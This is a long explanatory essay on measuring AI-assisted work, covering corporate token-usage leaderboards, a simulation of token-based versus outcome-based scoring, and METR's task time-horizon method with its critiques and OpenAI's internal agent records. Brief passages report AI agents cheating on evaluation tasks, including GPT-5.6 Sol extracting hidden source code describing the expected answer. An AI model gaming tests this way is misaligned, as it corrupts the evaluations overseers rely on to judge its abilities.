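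Amazon dropped Kirorank in May. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", and the company said the ranking had never been an approved tool. By late July, ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) was describing a general backlash. Companies were looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models, because many employees used the most expensive model for everything, including email.

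### What Amazon told its engineers in October

On 27 October Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers, which the engineer Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Tom's Hardware covered it under the headline *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, but the memo is less hostile to token counts than that suggests. Amazon's engineering leaders called token use and similar measures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warned that using them as targets would raise costs. They also wrote that these measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and expected them to keep doing so for some time.

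Amazon gave no figure for that claim, but explained that the teams that had embraced AI the most were delivering more and that people who weren't adopting it were falling behind. A correlation like this can come mostly from the difference between using AI and not using it, in which case it is little evidence of a difference between heavy and very heavy use. Consistent with this, Amazon advises managers to look at the lowest tenth of users to find out why AI isn't helping them, and at the highest tenth to check whether output has grown to match. If AI doesn't help with a job, Amazon wants the engineer to document why, and will treat that as "a finding, not a failing". Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo doesn't make clear whether token counts affect formal reviews or promotions.

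According to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*, the analytics firm Jellyfish found that the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as the average user and were twice as productive. The heaviest users produced more, but they used about five times as many tokens per unit of output.

### Why a useful count became a bad target

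As long as employees have no reason to care about their token counts, a manager can see from the counts who has found a use for an agent and who has never opened the tool. Once the count affects an employee's standing, the employee has a reason to pad it. Setting an agent to work on a made-up project takes a minute, and the employer pays for the tokens, while useful work takes as much effort as before. The manager sees only the total, which includes both padding and useful work.

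This is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gergely compares ranking employees by token use with the old practice of judging programmers by lines of code, which they could raise by writing code that nobody needed. Token counts are even easier to inflate, because an agent can use unnecessary tokens overnight.

Shopify's experience suggests that a token count can stay useful if someone examines the work behind it. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing, and he asked the biggest spenders what they were building. Anyone padding their use would have had to explain it to him. The company also cuts off an employee's access when their spending spikes within a day, and the employee can restore it if the spike was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed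 faults in Shopify's own systems.

### Scoring by verified results

If rewarding token use encourages waste, an employer could reward finished work instead. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much difference that would make, using simulated employees. In the main experiment, one language model played an employee supervising a second model that repaired bugs from real software projects. After each attempt, the simulated employee accepted the repair or asked for more work, for up to eight rounds. Hidden tests then determined whether the final version worked.

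The employees followed one of two policies. Under token-max, their instructions were to keep asking for extra tests, documentation and explanations, and to treat a longer exchange as a success. Under outcome-max, they were to get a correct fix as cheaply as possible. In a later stage, simulated firms ranked these employees with a matching score:

- token score = average tokens used per task
- outcome score = (verified solutions / cost of the AI) × (0.9 + 0.2ρ)

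ρ is higher for smaller successful repairs and ranges from 0 to 1, so it changes the score by at most 10% either way.

The table gives the main results for software repairs. The tokens are those the repairing model read and wrote, leaving out cached text.

| Experiment | Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Solved per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | Token-max | 51.3% | 21,500 | 23.8 |
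| Fixed instructions | Outcome-max | 50.3% | 9,400 | 53.6 |
| After both models had learned from practice | Token-max | 55.8% | 262,700 | 2.1 |
| After both models had learned from practice | Outcome-max | 63.0% | 91,500 | 6.9 |
| Told the goal, but not how to behave | Token-max | 37.5% | 183,400 | 2.05 |
| Told the goal, but not how to behave | Outcome-max | 37.5% | 175,400 | 2.14 |

In the first experiment, outcome-max solved about as many tasks as token-max with less than half the tokens, but it did worse on hard tasks, those that would take a person at least an hour. Token-max solved 43.6% of these and outcome-max 26.9%, though this comparison rests on only 13 tasks. In one pair of runs, both first attempts were already correct, and outcome-max stopped at 7,696 tokens while token-max continued to 33,602. In another pair, both first attempts were wrong. Token-max's persistent question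 about compatibility led to a working repair, while outcome-max approved a broken one.

The last two rows matter most for the leaderboards. When the simulated employees were told only the goal, and not whether to keep going or stop early, the gap almost disappeared. The estimated gain from outcome-max was 4.5%, with an interval from a 32% loss to a 62% gain. So the experiment shows the effect of wasteful supervision, but it can't show that rewarding token use causes it. The evidence for that comes from the engineers at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon.

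Solved tasks per million tokens is a far better measure than tokens alone, but it isn't a stable conversion rate between tokens and work. In the table, it ranges from 2.05 to 53.6 on the same kind of work, a factor of 26. The experiments used different models and sets of tasks, and both also change when a company switches AI suppliers.

Xu and colleagues also prove when extra computing improves the outcome score. If an employee has produced Y verified results at cost C, spending a further ΔC to get ΔY more results raises the ratio only if

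ΔY/ΔC > Y/C

If a company ranks employees by tasks solved per dollar of tokens, an employee who has solved 50 tasks for $100 can raise that ratio by spending another $10 only if it solves more than five additional tasks. This stops padding, but it can also stop profitable work. A hard repair worth $640 that costs $10 in tokens would earn the firm $630 before wages, yet it would lower the employee's ratio. A company that ranked people this way could expect them to avoid hard problems.

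In the firm simulation, each company had 12 employees, who attempted 240 tasks in each of five periods. After each period, the company replaced its three lowest-ranked employees with altered copies of the top three. The firm that ranked employees by tokens lost an average of $13,242 a period, while the one that ranked them by results made $2,605. In the token firm, higher-ranked employees tended to produce less verified value per dollar (a correlation of −0.46). The correlation in the other firm was +0.44, as expected, because its score already divides results by cost.

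The dollar figures depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers measured token use and whether repairs worked, but they assumed the value of each task ($16 to $640), a wage of $80 an hour, 15 minutes of supervision per attempt, and token prices from $0.07 to $1.10 per million. They also assumed that supervision takes longer when the exchange uses more tokens, which accounts for almost the whole difference between the firms. The token firm's costs averaged $21,044 a period, nearly all of it for assumed employee time. Even at 281,000 tokens a task, the highest average in the earlier experiments, tokens for 240 tasks would cost about $74 at the top price.

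Paying for results also requires someone to check them. The researchers designed a contract that gives employees a share of the value of verified work and fines them for approving defective work. They assumed that inspections are right 80% of the time. Under the contract, employees delivered 19.4 correct and 2.9 faulty pieces of work a week, compared with 38.3 correct and 61.3 faulty if they handed over everything. The firm's estimated profit was $275 a week, but the interval ran from a loss of $1,176 to a profit of $2,161.

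### A model of output with a review penalty

The time people spend checking AI output is also the central idea of a production model by Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*. It expresses a software team's output Q as

Q = A · N^(α+β) · T^β · e^(−λT)

N is the number of engineers and T is the average number of tokens each uses in a month. A is the quality of the working environment, such as its documentation. α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how strongly output responds to labour and to tokens. The last factor is the penalty. As T grows, engineers have more AI output to check, and λ sets how quickly the checking overwhelms them.

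To find the best T for a team of fixed size, take logarithms:

ln Q = ln A + (α+β) ln N + β ln T − λT

The slope with respect to T is β/T − λ. It is positive when T is small, because each extra token still helps, and it reaches zero at

T = β/λ

The curve of ln Q bends downwards everywhere (its second derivative is −β/T²), so output peaks at that point and falls beyond it. The best level does not depend on N, so it is the same for a team of five as for a team of 500. With Montes de Oca's example values, β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, the best level is 50 million tokens per engineer per month. An engineer who used 100 million would produce about 12% less than at the peak. These figures treat tokens as free. If tokens cost money, the best level is lower, because just below the peak an extra token adds almost no output but still costs money.

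Montes de Oca assumed the penalty in this model rather than measuring it. He chose its exponential form, then calculated the λ that would put the peak at 50 to 100 million tokens a month, which he took as a plausible ceiling for productive use based partly on practitioners' reports of heavy users. The 50 million in the example therefore restates his assumption. The values for β have somewhat more support. He derives a range of 0.20 to 0.49 from published experiments on AI and productivity, and Jellyfish's figures fit that range, since ten times the tokens for twice the output implies a β of about 0.3. But Jellyfish's heaviest users still produced more than the average user, so its figures show diminishing returns and no downturn.

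Meta's leaderboard is a harder test of the model because its total comes to about 700 million tokens per employee in 30 days, 14 times the example's peak. With the example's values, the model predicts that a typical employee would have produced less than 2% of what was possible, which is far too low even for a month of heavy waste. This is probably because the penalty also counts the notes an agent rereads, which nobody has to review. A penalty on the amount of output a person must check would be more believable, and a company could measure that penalty by timing reviews.

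### The case for heavy use

Defenders of high token use argue that people learn what AI can do by using it a lot, and that a visible count gets them started. Gergely, who is otherwise scathing about tokenmaxxing, thinks Shopify's dashboard did this by pushing developers to try tools that were still fairly weak in 2025. Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Fortune (2026) that tokenmaxxing was "directionally correct", though he would rather rank people by what they produce.

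If an engineer's tokens cost a given fraction of their salary, the company breaks even when the engineer's output rises by the same fraction. At Huang's figure of half a salary, output has to be one and a half times as high. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a full salary on tokens and is 5 to 10 times more productive. If so, each unit of that engineer's work costs between a fifth and two fifths of what it did before, and Bosworth is right to call it "easy money". But he was describing only his best engineer, and he did not say how he had measured the gain.

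Ordinary heavy users need a much smaller gain in output to justify their spending. Suppose the average developer uses $200 of tokens a month, as in Wang's example, and a heavy user ten times that. For a developer who costs $12,500 a month, the extra $1,800 pays for itself if output rises by about 14%. Jellyfish's heavy users were twice as productive as the average, so their spending could be well worth the money despite the poor return per token. However, the extra tokens may not have caused the higher output, because the best engineers may simply use AI more. Separating these explanations takes a randomised experiment.

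The learning argument justifies experiments, including failed ones, but not leaving an agent running overnight to climb a ranking. Thawar found that the total mattered less than the price of each token. The Shopify developers who had the highest cost per token were often doing in-depth work worth learning from.

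## METR's task-completion time horizons

Checking finished work, as the simulated firms did, gives a better measure than counting tokens, but it doesn't show how hard each piece of work was. METR, the nonprofit whose software tasks gave Epoch AI its task rate, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. From this it calculates an AI system's time horizon, the task length at which the system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

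People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can keep working on its own. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first collects tasks that a program can grade. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 of them for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

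METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had no successful human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

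Next, an AI agent tries each task six to eight times, within a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent succeeds by reaching a threshold that represents human performance. METR's staff also look for attempts that succeeded by cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

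p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

METR fits h and β to each agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same proportion as going from one hour to two.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

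t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### GPT-5 as an example

METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. With h = 137 minutes,

25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β)

Taking logarithms, −1.70 = −1.39/β, so β is about 0.815. The formula then gives these chances of success:

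| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 still had a one-in-four chance of completing a full day's task, but it wasn't fully reliable on short tasks either. The same formula puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because an accurate estimate would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it. An employer who can't check an agent's work would care most about the high-reliability end of the curve.

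The results are also more uneven than the smooth curve suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Using more tokens on repeated attempts would probably help only with the mixed group.

### A thousand one-hour problems

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each solve one without talking to each other. Searching ten million words for a few facts is a short task for the same reason. A long task is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

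A token total doesn't show whether the work was a thousand one-hour problems or a single thousand-hour project. At Epoch AI's rate of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, either would take 100 million to 1 billion tokens and count as 125 workdays. A model with a one-hour horizon should solve about half of the problems. Its chance of completing the project would be about 1 in 280, if the curve relating its success rate to task length had the same slope as GPT-5's and held at a thousand hours.

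Running a model on more chips raises the token total but not the model's time horizon. A company that runs ten times as many copies can solve ten times as many one-hour problems, but it can't complete longer tasks unless the copies can divide the work or catch each other's mistakes. The work that Epoch AI's seven million digital workers could do would therefore depend heavily on whether their horizon was one hour or one month. The horizon also doesn't measure how many copies a company can afford to run.

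### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR published its first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. In the fuller paper, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days.

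Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts. An early GPT-4 model repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, though it was failing at harder tasks.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. Some models' horizons changed a lot although the models themselves hadn't. GPT-5 went from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and some newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time for recent years fell:

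| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the 197 days in the first row includes the old estimates for models before 2023.

By then the best models were already close to the suite's limit. In January the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, after joining METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many tasks that few were left to measure its horizon.

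Near that limit, small choices in the analysis make a large difference. That month METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently. A gentler slope also predicts more success on very long tasks, so removing the failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

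About 15% of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions. Excluding them reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

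### The November 2026 update

METR rebuilt its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months.

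A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with about 3.4 for the 2025 paper's 207 days. Some reports, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give the original chart's doubling time as four months, which would make the change look small. Four months is closer to the January suite's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. That suite also estimates 89 days for models since 2024, and the new figure lies between the two. Growth has therefore remained fast this year, but the new figure isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

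Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that a program cannot grade. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. The researchers rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had begun to test this kind of reasoning before the update. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, the five tasks included a set of conceptual arguments and a cheaper version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

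A likely reason for the gap is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so it works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The results don't show that models lack judgement altogether. There were only a few such tasks, and researchers who design evaluations for a living probably set a higher standard than most people could meet. The ratings also improved within a year. But METR can't put these results on the same scale as the horizon, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The working-week horizon therefore applies to work with a checkable answer, and it is still unknown how much of it carries over to other work.

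### GPT-6 Astra without reasoning tokens

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure what the model can do without reasoning tokens, its written chain of thought (CoT). The testers used 37 sets of questions from an earlier study, including mathematics, logic puzzles and code. In 31 of the sets, the answer to each question is a single token. They instructed Astra to answer immediately, and it used no reasoning tokens.

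The first estimate of Astra's 50% horizon was two and a half hours, but the testers didn't trust it because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of questions, and the questions weren't long enough to show where it would start to fail. They therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They roughly estimate that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

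One reader objected that the testers had no evidence for the assumed failures, which contradict the fitted curve's predictions. The testers replied that the curve means little when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. They also varied the number and length of the imaginary sets they added, and the median estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The objection is fair, but it affects the estimate's exact value more than its rough size.

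Astra's ordinary horizon of about 40 hours is 60 to 160 times as long as its horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without reasoning. The difference can't be attributed entirely to reasoning tokens, because the two tests used different tasks. METR's agents can run programs, read error messages and try again, while Astra had to answer most of the questions in the test without reasoning with one token and no tools. A fairer comparison would test Astra on METR's tasks with and without reasoning.

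The testers made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model, Astra, the same questions with and without a list of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) at the end. These filler tokens gave Astra no information, but its 77% score on competition mathematics rose by 6.5 percentage points with 50 of them and by 12.4 points with 500. Extra tokens probably help because the model does more computing before it has to answer. But 1,000 filler tokens produced no larger a gain than 500, and on one test of strategic reasoning ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

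So tokens increase capability, but not at a fixed rate. In the mathematics test, the first 50 tokens produced about half of the improvement that 500 did, and another 500 produced no further improvement.

### Too few long tasks

The best-known criticism of the horizon is that it depends on very little data about long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that one estimate rested on 14 samples. It also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first release, succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The estimate was this low because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

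METR has since tested how much its horizon estimates depend on the shape of the curve. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The usual curve, changed to give every model the same slope, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

The human times are another weak point. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

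When some listed task times are too long and others too short, the longest listed times tend to be overestimates, which makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Limiting every task to eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

METR accepts most of this. It says that reasonable changes to the analysis usually keep its estimates within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than any of these changes. For many models, that choice alone could halve or double the horizon.

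### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizon

The trend is still useful despite the uncertainty in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in November with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were fragile. An error across all tasks as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

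The mathematics explains why. Suppose that every human time is wrong by the same factor c. Each horizon h then becomes c × h, and on the logarithmic scale that METR uses to fit the trend,

ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h

Every model's point moves up or down by the same amount, ln c, so the slope of the line through the points stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

One of ErnestScribbler's changes was to count failed human attempts. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so leaving out the failures discards a lot of information. For example, a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which offsets some or all of the reduction that METR's correction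 for noisy times suggests.

An error that differs between short and long tasks could still change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler, for example, asked METR for the data to check whether it had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it had, the listed times for those tasks are too short for a typical expert, and METR underestimates both recent models' horizons and the rate of growth.

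*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a different kind of distortion, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore only a little harder for an AI than a 3-minute one, while a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, although human time increases tenfold in both cases.

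Fithian's result matters most for the years when the best models were crossing the flat stretch. In the January suite, two 2023 versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Part of the rapid growth between them may therefore have needed less improvement than the chart suggests. This doesn't explain the growth since then, which has been on the straight part of the line.

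The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time by much more than 10%. Enlarging the suite in January cut it by a fifth for models since 2023. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. Errors in timing people have little effect on the trend, but anyone who quotes a doubling time should also say which tasks it comes from.

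### New hires and tidy tasks

METR's time horizons compare an AI with a person who is new to the job. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for an employee who knows the project. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

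If that ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. The ratio is probably smaller for a week-long task, because the newcomer learns the system along the way. Still, a manager who hears that AI can do a week's work needs to know whether that work would take a newcomer or a maintainer a week.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, and the person doing them never has to find out what a customer wants. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when it scores the work as a whole instead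 of relying on automatic tests.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a horizon measured on software tasks can't represent the whole economy. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

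## What AI companies record about AI's share of their own work

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI agents. These records cover work that somebody wanted done, at companies that get the newest models first and have strong reasons to use them.

OpenAI has published the most detail, in two 2026 posts titled *Research acceleration*. The 6 September post, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, describes the method. The 18 November follow-up is subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a common phrase for the way AI does very well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder.

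### How OpenAI judges a task

A task in these records is a request to a coding agent from someone in OpenAI's research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, and leaves out those whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI's results depend on an AI's judgement and on estimated human times. METR times people and writes a grading program for each task, but nobody could do that for every request in a working day. Leaving out the uncertain cases also biases OpenAI's sample towards work with a checkable outcome, though METR's tasks have a stronger bias of this kind.

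The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The table counts a task as a success only if nobody intervened, which is a strict standard. From January to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks when some steering was allowed, twice the rate in the table. Researchers still got the result on the steered tasks, but they had to monitor the agent.

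Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see 52% succeed. If it learned to make four in five of its requests monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so some of the improvement in the table may come from better choices about what to delegate.

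### Twelve minutes at 80% success

Naam's comparison uses the 80% horizon. He says a horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its large model from October 2026.

The 12 minutes fits OpenAI's published success rates. METR's curve can be rewritten as

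ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

This calculation uses the geometric middle of each band as its length, which gives 2.8 and 5.7 hours. For October, the left side of the equation is −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours. It falls by 0.46 while ln t rises by 0.69, so β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then about 2 hours 13 minutes, and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. For March, the same calculation gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

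The 50% horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This agrees with Naam's complaint that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. But two success rates for tasks of several hours are weak evidence about 15-minute tasks, and the changing mix of tasks affects the results for both months.

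The benchmark side of Naam's ratio is also an estimate. He started from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for a model across many benchmarks, and converted it into an equivalent METR horizon. For the ratios of 33 and 41 he matched the models, which implies benchmark horizons of about six and a half hours for OpenAI and six for Google. The ratios of 133 and 177 use the estimated frontier on 1 September. Matching the models cuts the ratios by about three quarters and makes the comparison fairer. Naam also compared the internal records with the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress, and got ratios of 111 and 114.

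### How much of the gap is real

An addendum to Naam's article responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second mostly affects the frontier ratios, since the model-matched ratios don't depend on which company leads. The third matters more because it has a particularly large effect on the 80% horizon.

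Suppose that 15% of requests at every length are impossible, perhaps because the data a researcher asked for doesn't exist. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest (0.80/0.85). On the curve for GPT-5 in the last section, the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, but the 94% horizon is under 5 minutes. The impossible requests would therefore cut the measured 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon would fall only by about a third, from 137 minutes to 88. METR removes or repairs broken tasks before testing, but requests in ordinary work aren't screened this way.

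The gap is smaller at 50% success. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply. OpenAI's staff used a mix of models, so this comparison is rougher than Naam's.

Much of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's time. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, and in its one small comparison newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. OpenAI doesn't specify in its post whose time it estimates. If its classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows the code, a ratio of that size would account for most or all of an 18-fold difference, though the newcomer's disadvantage probably shrinks on week-long tasks.

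METR has responded to the problem by testing less tidy work, and Naam credits it for that. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in the title of the November update, which ends "and are getting harder to measure". Naam gives strong evidence against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary work at one's own company. The evidence is weaker against METR, which warned against that reading, and it doesn't show that the models are 33 times less capable than their benchmark scores suggest.

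### Agent workdays

OpenAI also publishes a rough worker-equivalent based on time instead of tokens, dividing the agents' total running time by eight hours. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and in October the average was 5.7 per researcher, eleven times its earlier level. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

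eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) warns that the 3.1 measures work handed over, not researchers replaced. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts the same as one that succeeds.

Counting tokens would give a very different number for the same activity. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used up to $23,000. At Epoch AI's price of $10 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 240 million tokens, or 24 workdays at 10 million tokens each. At the average of $0.99 per million that SemiAnalysis pays, it buys about 240 workdays.

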